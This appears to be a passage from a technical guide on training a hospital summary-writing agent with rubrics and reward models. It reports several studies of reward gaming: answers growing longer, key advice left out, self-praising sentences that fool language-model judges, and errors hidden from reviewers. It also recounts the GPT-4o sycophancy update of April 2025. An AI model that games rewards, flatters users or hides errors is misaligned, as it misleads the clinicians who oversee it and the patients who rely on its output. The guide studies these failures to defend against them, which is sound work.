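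The panel takes a lot of computation because three large models assess every criterion. The researchers also tried a check that uses only the agent. At each checkpoint, the agent writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its instructions. Software then calculates the probability per token that the agent assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the agent learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. Across the four runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's. A hospital could use it to decide when to stop training, but it would not reveal a bad rubric because it only measures how well the agent follows the rubric it has.

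### When the rubric leaves out what to avoid

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical agent from the strong-judge run with the original model. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained agent's answers on about 86% of questions. Without a rubric, the same models preferred the original's on about 78%. Their average ratings without the rubric were as follows:

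| Quality (1–7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to errors or material it should avoid. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims altogether. The share of claims that were false hardly changed as answers met more of the criteria for what to include. A physician with five minutes will find a summary almost three times as long harder to check, even if each sentence is as reliable as before.

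The instructions to the panel may exaggerate the loss, because they required the models to give special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The overall rating fell more than twice as far under the weak judge as under the strong one, so paying for the better judge still helped.

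Gaming can also make documents shorter. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) compares four rewards for training the same chest X-ray model. One was RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings in a generated report, and the relations between them, with those in the radiologist's report. Training on it cut the average report from 207 characters to 93. RadGraph-F1 rose slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, but every other measure got worse. For example, the score for identifying common chest conditions fell from 49.0 to 34.1.

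The metric penalises findings that don't match the original report, so the model probably gained by leaving out whatever it was unsure of. A physician might like the shorter reports, and a hospital that watches only for drafts getting longer would miss this kind of gaming. The other three rewards improved every measure. One of them, RadCliQ, combines several metrics, including RadGraph-F1. Training on RadCliQ raised RadGraph-F1 to 25.8, more than training on RadGraph-F1 alone did. The researchers scored all the reports with automatic metrics, so it is unclear how much better a radiologist would have found them.

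### How easy criteria pay for a missed one

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum also causes much of it. In a sum, a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another, as when Draft A's layout made up for its errors. A correct emergency referral and a reminder to drink water can earn the same credit, but the reminder is much easier to write, so the model learns to include the reminder first.

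The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own criteria, which is the kind of score such training is meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular person, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

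Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell about 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps. Answers became almost four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. The model's score on a multiple-choice medical exam fell by less than three points, so it had probably kept most of its medical knowledge and become worse at putting the important part first.

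Reward gaming can be predicted without training a model. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

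Deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than a paraphrase did. A hospital could run the same test in an afternoon by taking summaries that physicians know to be correct, removing mention of the nodule from some, putting lisinopril back into others, and adding a paragraph of general advice to the rest. If the general advice raises the reward by more than the errors lower it, the reward isn't ready for training.

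### Grouping criteria that must hold together

The study's remedy, called ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups. A draft earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. If $q_i$ is 1 when a draft meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, group $k$ earns

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in k} |w_i|\Big)\prod_{i \in k} q_i,$$

and the reward is the total over all groups divided by the total weight.

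Suppose the hospital has ten equally weighted criteria, split into groups of four, three and three. The first group covers medication, including the drug dose.

| What the draft misses | Reward as a sum | Reward with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Only the drug dose, in the first group | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Two minor items, both in the third group | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Two minor items, one in the second group and one in the third | 0.8 | 0.4 |

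Under the sum, the draft that omits the dose scores higher than the draft that misses two minor items from the third group. Grouping reverses that order, but the last row shows that grouping doesn't account for importance by itself. When the minor items are in different groups, the draft without the dose scores higher again, by a wider margin than under the sum. Whoever sorts the criteria is in effect deciding which mistakes are serious, and should put minor items together.

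Grouping also means that the agent gains more from meeting a new criterion when it already meets the others in the group reliably. If it meets each of the other three medication criteria half the time, independently, then learning to get the dose right adds 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05, to its expected reward. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.29. If the criteria were scored separately and summed, the improvement would always add 0.1.

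In addition to sorting, ProRubric uses a language model to rewrite each group as a short paragraph. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the draft contains. For the baby with a fever, that condition could be delaying urgent care.

The researchers compared this with other remedies on the medical questions.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
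|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score after reading the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
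| ProRubric, KL coefficient 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Limiting length made the answers 42% shorter but barely helped, so length seems to be more a symptom than a cause. Changing the weights didn't help either. In the earlier comparison of Drafts A and B, lower weights for presentation put the accurate draft ahead, but weights that rank two existing drafts correctly can still leave plenty of easy points for an agent to find during training.

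ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, and its agent still scored well below the original model on appropriateness. A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, and the agent's answers were still three times as long as the original model's. Asking the judge for one overall score did just as well without any grouping, which is consistent with the success of holistic scoring in *Rubrics as Rewards*. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the all-or-nothing rule in particular. The better methods all avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results.

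Under a weighted sum, the KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the gain in coverage, as Gao and colleagues' findings would suggest. A weaker penalty combined with ProRubric gave slightly lower appropriateness but more coverage. This may be the most useful setting in the table for a cautious hospital, although the researchers highlighted such settings after seeing the results.

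Plain supervised fine-tuning beat all of these. A model trained to copy example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 on appropriateness and had about the same coverage as ProRubric. It did worse outside that task, losing 5.7 points on the medical exam. That loss might be acceptable to a hospital that needs an agent to write one kind of document.

Grouping could also make judging errors more likely. The most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was crediting a criterion when the draft met only part of it. In ProRubric, the judge gives one verdict for a whole group, which is in effect a large criterion with many parts. Having the judge assess each criterion separately and letting software apply the all-or-nothing rule would probably be safer, but the study didn't test this.

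### A different result for writing

The harm was not universal. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, then had two other language models, which saw no rubric, compare answers from before and after training. The table shows how often each judge preferred the answers from before training, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
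|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on a weighted sum. Training on a weighted sum also raised a separate appropriateness score by 16 points in writing, but lowered it by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. ProRubric raised the writing score more, by 24.3 points.

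*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves the reason open. Writing models may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end, or readers may want more from a story or a proposal than from an answer about a feverish baby. A discharge summary is a piece of writing with medical consequences, so it isn't safe to assume that either result applies to it. A hospital would have to measure what happens with its own documents.

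### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step, so another remedy is to keep changing the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They scored all the drafts for one question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those drafts with each other. Evaluation always used the full rubric.

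Randomly removing criteria leaves the direction of training unchanged on average, but it makes the reward noisier for drafts that rely on one criterion. Suppose one draft leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With half the criteria removed at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first draft and 1 point for the second. Training should therefore move more slowly towards tricks that raise the score on one criterion than towards broad improvement. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

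They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models on other benchmarks. The table gives the results for the largest model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Field | Criteria removed | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
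| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping at the peak would have been far better than continuing with dropout, and it requires only the occasional outside scoring that revealed the peak. The training reward did not show the decline, as it averaged at least 94% late in all of these runs.

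The gains were smaller and less consistent in the smaller models. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which drafts differ most did worse still, scoring 27.0 late in training. This is further evidence against trying to fix a rubric by reweighting it, although this method set its weights by a different rule from the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

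Dropout is less effective when some criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being removed, at least one of them remains seven times in eight, so a tidy layout is still usually rewarded. Removing similar criteria as a group removes all three half the time, and in the experiments this improved scores further in both fields.

A hospital should be careful about which criteria it lets the software remove. These runs went through the data only about 1.3 times, so many questions came up only once. If the nodule criterion appears in one patient's rubric and the software happens to remove it when that case comes up, the agent isn't penalised for omitting the nodule. Exempting a few essential criteria from dropout would avoid this, but those criteria would also be the easiest to game because they always count.

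### How far to trust the reference judges

Most of these findings come from one language model grading another's output. People judged the summaries in the two early OpenAI studies, but Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the ground truth, and the rubric studies used commercial language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether answers met the criteria for appropriateness, which clinicians had written.

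Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies the criteria experts passed and those they failed, and scored it out of 100. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. By this test, the panel was no closer to experts than the strong judge it was checking. Some of the 15% to 21% exploitation under that judge may therefore be ordinary disagreement between models. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it also includes the trend over time and the fall in HealthBench scores.

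In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a similar measure), but it was worse at judging whether an answer's level of detail was right (0.45 against 0.57). The measured fall in appropriateness also depended on the judge. It was 8.2 points when the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge, and 28.1 points when it was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In science, the two judges that compared answers without a rubric disagreed almost completely about which model was better.

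As Yang and colleagues point out, a reference judge with a constant bias can't make a score fall while the training judge's score rises, but the effect of a bias against long or repetitive answers changes as the answers change. By the end of the science run without dropout, every answer was hitting the length limit. Physicians might penalise those answers as heavily as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, or less heavily.

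The researchers tested the rubric remedies mainly on answers to single questions, which are much shorter than a chart-based summary and don't have to agree with a patient's records. A hospital can use the same methods but needs its own physicians to confirm that they work. Reviewing 50 drafts from each of six checkpoints, at 20 minutes a draft, would take the physicians 100 hours. That many reviews is enough to show whether a large rise in reward reflects better drafts, but not to locate precisely where quality peaks.

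## Keeping the loop valid as drafts, reviewers and rules change

A reward is based on the drafts, reviewers and rules of a particular time. Drift is any later change in these that makes the reward invalid, and it can happen during a training run or in the months between runs.

| What changes | How it shows in the hospital's records |
|---|---|
| The agent writes new kinds of draft | The reward model predicts fresh judgements less well, or nearly every draft gets full marks on the rubric |
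| Reviewers change their standards or check less | Old drafts get different scores when physicians rate them again, or edits become rarer while careful checks find as many errors as before |
| The domain's rules change | From a certain date, reviewers correct the same statement in draft after draft |
| Approved AI drafts become reference texts | Drafts match the newer references better, but not the ones physicians wrote unaided |

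Experiments and exam data support the concerns about shifting standards and new kinds of draft, but those about new rules, reused drafts and growing reliance on drafts are supported mostly by argument.

### Drafts unlike those the reviewers judged

The KL penalty slows the agent's movement away from the drafts that reviewers judged, but doesn't stop it, so new drafts may contain things that nobody thought to reward or forbid. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to praise their own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the language-model judge. A discharge summary ending "all findings that need follow-up are listed above" might fool a judge in the same way, and a rubric written before training probably wouldn't penalise that sentence.

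A rubric can also become less useful without any gaming, because a criterion that every draft for a chart meets no longer separates them. *RARE* (2026) tracked when all eight attempts at a task first received full credit on each original criterion. The number of criteria that had reached that point grew as training went on, and grew faster later in the run.

*DRACO* (2026) trains agents on long tasks. With fixed rubrics, the reward reached the mid-90s out of 100 within about 25 steps and stayed there. With rubrics that changed during training, it averaged 67 and 74 in two runs. The method deliberately picks criteria that at least one attempt is likely to fail, so the lower averages don't show that the agents were worse. Agents trained with the full version of the method scored 91.3 on the fixed rubrics, which they had never trained on. A hospital that revises its rubric therefore can't compare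 rewards from before and after the change.

### Standards that change while people grade

Reviewers' standards can change within one session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use a tool that turns criteria and thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. The practitioners graded lists of names and other entities that a language model had extracted from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two began by failing any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

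People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, just to be consistent with their earlier grades. Training on such a grade would teach the agent a standard the grader no longer held.

A study of nine developers grading short lists is weak evidence about physicians, who have professional training and written guidelines. But a discharge summary leaves more room for interpretation than a list of names. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. If physicians do the same, each new version of the agent could change what they look for. One participant suggested that everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A hospital could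 easily do this with its physicians, then have them regrade those drafts once they have agreed on the rubric.

Over longer periods, people who mark essays can become stricter or more lenient, which testing researchers call severity drift. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, cites several studies in which some raters stayed stable and others changed gradually. Uto's model therefore centres a rater's severity in each session on the previous session's value:

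$$\beta_{r,t} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\ \sigma_r).$$

Here $\beta_{r,t}$ is the severity of rater $r$ in session $t$, and the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of that rater's change between sessions. The scale is set so that the ability of the people being assessed has a standard deviation of 1. If a physician's $\sigma_r$ is 0.1, her severity will usually change little from one session to the next. But the changes accumulate, and after 25 sessions her severity will typically have moved by $0.1 \times \sqrt{25}$, or 0.5.

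Studies of real exams disagree about how much this matters. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed the raters of a national writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency changed over time, making it difficult to predict one year's marking from another's. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Opposite changes can cancel out in a total score, but they would still distort rewards calculated separately for each trait.

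Comparisons protect against a physician becoming more generous to every draft, but not against her starting to care about different things.

### Growing trust in the drafts

Automation bias can weaken a single review, and it may get worse as physicians read one good draft after another. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that clinicians may come to see AI notes as good enough and review them less and less carefully, particularly when short of time. They add that trainees who write fewer notes may get less practice at deciding what matters in a case. Those trainees might later be worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. The argument is plausible, but the article contains no measurements of reviewers over time.

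The usual records might not show such a change. Suppose training cuts the share of drafts with a material error from 15% to 10%, while the false approval rate rises from 50% to 80%. The share of drafts that go out with an error then rises from 7.5% to 8%. But the share in which physicians catch an error falls from 7.5% to 2%, which looks like a large improvement if only caught errors are recorded.

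### New guidelines and court decisions

A new rule can make old judgements wrong. Suppose a guideline changes the recommended wait before rescanning a nodule like the patient's from three months to six. The hospital has 1,000 comparisons decided by this interval. Physicians preferred "three months" in the 800 made before the change and "six months" in the 200 made after it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of them would learn an 80% preference for the outdated advice, a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. The hospital would need 600 more comparisons favouring "six months" just to bring that gap to zero.

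Patent grants, which Lee used as rewards, have the same weakness. If a court later narrowed what counts as patentable, claims granted under the old law would keep their full reward unless someone removed them.

These examples follow from how reward models work and don't show how often the problem occurs. But the vaccination reply in Biro and colleagues' study showed that reviewers can't be relied on to catch outdated advice.

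Writing criteria from current sources should help keep them valid as rules change. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a research agent on rubrics that a language model had written either from memory or after a web search. The agent started at 37.5 on HealthBench. Training on the rubrics written from memory lowered its score to 34.8, while training on the search-based ones left it almost unchanged at 37.9. Across four benchmarks, the search-based rubrics led by 1.1 points on average. The experiment didn't test a change of rules, but a model writing from memory can't draw on a guideline newer than its training data.

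### Approved drafts as reference texts

The thousands of signed summaries a hospital produces are a convenient source of training examples, but they may contain errors that the physician missed. If a physician signs Draft A without noticing the missing nodule, the next agent may learn from it to leave such findings out. A metric that compares new drafts with approved ones could then penalise a draft for mentioning the nodule.

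Whether errors build up depends on how many of them reviewers remove. Let $e_n$ be the share of drafts with an error in round $n$, $c$ the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, and $a$ the share of drafts in which each new agent introduces an error of its own. If the next agent also copies every error left in the references, and the old and new errors fall in different drafts, then

$$e_{n+1} = (1-c)\,e_n + a.$$

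The error rate settles at $a/c$. When $a$ is 5%, that is about 6% if reviewers catch 80% of errors, and 15% if they catch only a third, as the average physician did with the patient messages. Reusing approved drafts is therefore fairly safe with careful reviewers but much riskier with hurried ones.

A language-model judge may not detect the build-up. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites research in which judges favoured outputs from their own model family and accepted wrong answers at rates of up to 50%. This research didn't test reused drafts, so the build-up has been inferred but not measured. Recording who wrote the first version of each reference is an easy precaution. The hospital should also keep a set of summaries that physicians wrote without seeing an AI draft.

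### Revising the rubric during training

Rezaei and colleagues tried to update the rubric as the agent changed. At each training step, the current agent and an earlier version of it write answers to the same question. A language model compares eight pairs of these answers, turns any differences the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria, and merges duplicates. The judge then scores the agent's answers on the original human-written criteria plus about eight new ones.

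They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with questions in science and mathematics.

| Training | Score on experts' rubrics |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.6 |
| Human-written criteria only | 39.2 |
| Plus new criteria from single answers | 40.9 |
| Plus new criteria from pairs of answers | 41.5 |

Adding criteria to the human-written rubrics produced most of the improvement, and comparing answers in pairs added little more. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, the win rate rose by 8.6 percentage points over training with human-written criteria alone, but by only 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers.

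The method has a mathematical justification. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which a complete rubric would push the agent, $g_R$ the direction in which the current rubric pushes it, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_I |w_I|.$$

Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. But the result assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight, and a language model can easily add one that doesn't.

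Shao and colleagues keep a permanent set of criteria from the initial search and a second set that changes during training. At each step, a language model reads all the agent's answers to a question and proposes criteria that reward newly found strengths or penalise tricks, such as copying source text word for word to improve citation scores. The software drops criteria from the changing set if all the answers score the same on them, and keeps those on which scores differ most. Without the changing set, the average benchmark score was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training continued.

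That pruning rule would be dangerous without the permanent set. If every draft omitted the nodule, they would all score zero on the nodule criterion and the software would delete that criterion, so a hospital should make essential criteria permanent.

*RARE* isolated the effect of one rubric revision by training two copies of the same agent on the same data, one with the old rubric and one with the revised version. Across several video styles, the copy with the revised rubric scored an average of 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. This is good evidence that the revision itself helped, though 20 steps are too few to show how long the benefit lasts.

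Language models write the new criteria in both Rezaei and colleagues' method and *DR Tulu*, but experts may well write better ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. But no physician could check eight new criteria for every chart at every step. It would be more realistic to collect the proposed criteria during a run and have physicians review the most common ones before the next run.

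### Dated versions and fresh judgements

*MetaRubric* works in stages and keeps the rubric fixed within each one. At the end of each stage, it gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the agent fails more often and clarifies ambiguous wording without changing its core meaning. This would suit a hospital because each version of the reward would have a start date and an end date.

The hospital should store every judgement with its date and the versions of the agent, the rubric and the relevant guidelines. When the advice on nodules changes, staff can find the judgements that depend on it. If these make up 120 of 5,000 stored comparisons, re-judging them at 10 minutes each would take 20 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for the full set.

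Staff should test even small changes to the rubric's wording before using them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes deliberately misleading rubric edits that looked natural and left benchmark results intact, yet cut accuracy in a targeted area by up to 27.9%. A model trained on the resulting labels kept the bias even after the rubric was replaced. Edits made in good faith are unlikely to do as much damage, but the hospital can check for problems by scoring the same batch of drafts with both versions of the rubric and asking a physician to review those whose scores change most.

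The reward model also needs to be tested on fresh judgements of the current agent's drafts. Suppose it originally predicted 72% of physicians' choices correctly. With 200 new comparisons, which would take about 33 hours, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a drop to 60% would be clear but a drop to 69% would not. A clear drop could mean that the drafts or the physicians have changed, and rating old drafts again helps to separate the two.

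### Rating old drafts again

Suppose physicians rated a large batch of drafts in January on the seven-point scale. In July, the hospital picks 40 of those drafts at random as anchor drafts and mixes them with new ones. The same physicians rate the whole set without knowing which drafts are old. The anchors haven't changed, so a change in their average score must come from the physicians or from chance.

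The anchors' mean score rises by 0.3, and the differences between each draft's two ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the rise is

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{40}} = 0.13,$$

so the true rise is probably between about 0.05 and 0.55. The physicians have apparently become more lenient. If the new drafts score 0.5 higher than January's did, 0.3 of that increase is probably leniency, which leaves about 0.2 as possible improvement.

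Even that 0.2 is uncertain. If the 0.5 leniency estimate has a standard error of 0.10, the standard error of the remaining 0.2 is $\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.10^2}$, or 0.16. The real improvement could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. Using 160 anchors would halve the standard error of the leniency estimate, but would take about 13 hours of reviewing instead of just over three.

The hospital should choose anchor drafts at random because scores are partly luck. If it chose the drafts with the lowest January scores, many would score higher in July even if the physicians' standards hadn't changed. The hospital should also set aside anchors affected by a new guideline, since outdated advice should score lower.

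Subtracting 0.3 assumes that the physicians became equally lenient towards old and new drafts. They may instead have come to prefer the agent's current style, in which case the anchors would underestimate the increase in leniency towards new drafts. Physicians might also recognise an old draft by its style, which would defeat the blinding.

The anchors show that scores changed between January and July, but not which scores were more accurate. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a study of England's national writing tests in 2008, measured markers' severity against "true" marks from an expert panel. A hospital could similarly have two physicians score each anchor with the full chart and plenty of time. If the regular reviewers' rating of Draft A had risen from 5 to 6, the two physicians' score would show whether the reviewers had become more or less accurate.

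## Checking accuracy separately from approval

The two physicians who score anchor drafts with the full chart and plenty of time could score new drafts the same way. The hospital would then know how often the agent is wrong, whether or not a reviewer noticed.

### An audit that training never uses

Each month, the hospital draws a random sample of all the agent's drafts, including those that nobody used. The auditor is a physician who didn't rate the draft and doesn't know how anyone else judged it or which version of the agent wrote it. She has no time limit. She reads the chart first and lists what the family doctor needs to know. Then she checks every statement in the draft against its source and looks for the items on her list. For each error, she records its severity and the page of the chart that proves it, so a colleague can check her work.

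Reading the chart first is slow, but an auditor who started with Draft A would probably miss the nodule just as the ward physician did.

The hospital must keep the audit results out of the reward. Otherwise the agent could learn to exploit whatever the auditors overlook, and the hospital would have no independent measure left. Picking the version with the best audit score causes a milder form of the same problem. If ten versions are all 75% accurate and auditors read 300 drafts from each, the best score will be almost four percentage points too high on average, just by chance. The hospital therefore needs to audit a fresh sample of drafts from the chosen version before anyone quotes its accuracy.

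Severe errors may remain even when an audit finds none. If a share $p$ of drafts contain a severe error, the chance of finding none in 300 drafts is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The true rate may therefore still be as high as 1%, which would mean 200 severe errors a year at a hospital that writes 20,000 summaries. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of automatic judges, applies it to 25 cases with no false alarms and gets an upper limit of about 12%.

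Some documents need more expertise than any one auditor has. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, estimate accuracy from specialists who can only rule answers out. Suppose each question has four possible answers and a specialist rejects one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. A system with accuracy $A$ avoids the rejected answer whenever it is right, and two-thirds of the time when it is wrong. It therefore avoids that answer in a share $q = A + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-A)$ of cases, which gives

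$$A = 3q - 2.$$

If the system avoids the rejected answer 92% of the time, its accuracy is about 76%. At 75% accuracy, this method needs about 3.7 times as many verdicts as full marking for the same precision. It also works only for multiple-choice questions, so a hospital could use it to check a summary's choice among four diagnoses, but not to check the whole summary.

### Planting known errors in ordinary review

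The audit measures the agent's accuracy. To measure how well reviewers catch errors, staff take drafts that auditors found accurate, plant one known error in each and return them to the ordinary queue. If a physician signs one of these drafts, the software stops it before it reaches the patient's record and shows her the error. Staff also keep these drafts out of the training data.

Physicians should know that this happens, but not when. Knowing may make them check more carefully, so the measured catch rate is probably a little higher than it would otherwise be.

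Suppose they catch 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70%. With $\hat p = 0.7$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

gives 57.5% to 80.1%, or about 58% to 80%. That is too wide to detect a modest decline. If physicians caught 36 of 60 the next quarter, the drop of ten points could easily be chance.

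The total can also hide a low catch rate for one type of error. If the 42 caught errors were 27 of 30 wrong statements and 15 of 30 omissions, the catch rate for omissions would be only 50%, with an interval of 33% to 67%.

Audits are the best source of errors to plant, because they show which mistakes this agent makes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of 19 ways to corrupt a claim, such as reversing cause and effect, getting one key detail wrong, or presenting old information as current, as the lisinopril line in Draft A does. None of the 19 is an omission, so staff would have to add omissions themselves, for instance by deleting the follow-up scan from a correct summary.

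### When to accept an update

The hospital should write down its rule for accepting a new version before it sees any results. A reasonable rule would let the new agent replace the old one only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The 95% interval for the change in audited accuracy excludes a fall of more than five percentage points.
- Auditors find no severe error in 300 of its drafts.
- The share of drafts that contain a material error and still win approval has not risen by more than chance would explain.
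- No auditor has an unresolved objection, even one that the numbers don't support.

Approval matters only among versions that pass. The five-point margin is a judgement, and a hospital with more auditors could afford a stricter one.

Suppose approval rises from 70% to 82% while audited accuracy stays at 75%. If the hospital audited 300 drafts from each version on different patients, the interval for the change in accuracy would be about ±7 points, and the update would fail the first condition. Having both versions write summaries for the same 300 patients is better. If one draft is accurate and the other isn't for 10% of those patients, the interval shrinks to about ±3.6 points and the update passes.

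Physicians approve more drafts than the 75% that are accurate. Even if they approve every accurate draft, 7% of all drafts are both wrong and approved, and the actual share could be higher. To find it, the hospital has to compare the audit with the physicians' decisions on the same drafts. The table shows two of the many possibilities for the update.

| | Accurate drafts approved | Inaccurate drafts approved | Overall approval | Wrong and approved, as a share of all drafts |
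|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 80% | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Update, if it mainly presents accurate drafts better | 96% | 40% | 82% | 10% |
| Update, if it mainly hides errors better | 84% | 76% | 82% | 19% |

In the middle row, the hospital can accept the update because physicians reject fewer good drafts, which saves them work. In the bottom row, the update nearly doubles the number of wrong summaries that go out, so the hospital should keep the current agent. If nobody has matched approvals to audited drafts, the hospital should delay the update, because false approvals rose sharply in Wen and colleagues' experiment while correctness barely changed.

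### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) illustrates the risk of releasing a model without a condition about auditors' objections. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April.

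The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so they had no measurement to support their concern. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches when qualitative signals indicate problems such as hallucination or deception, even if user tests look good.

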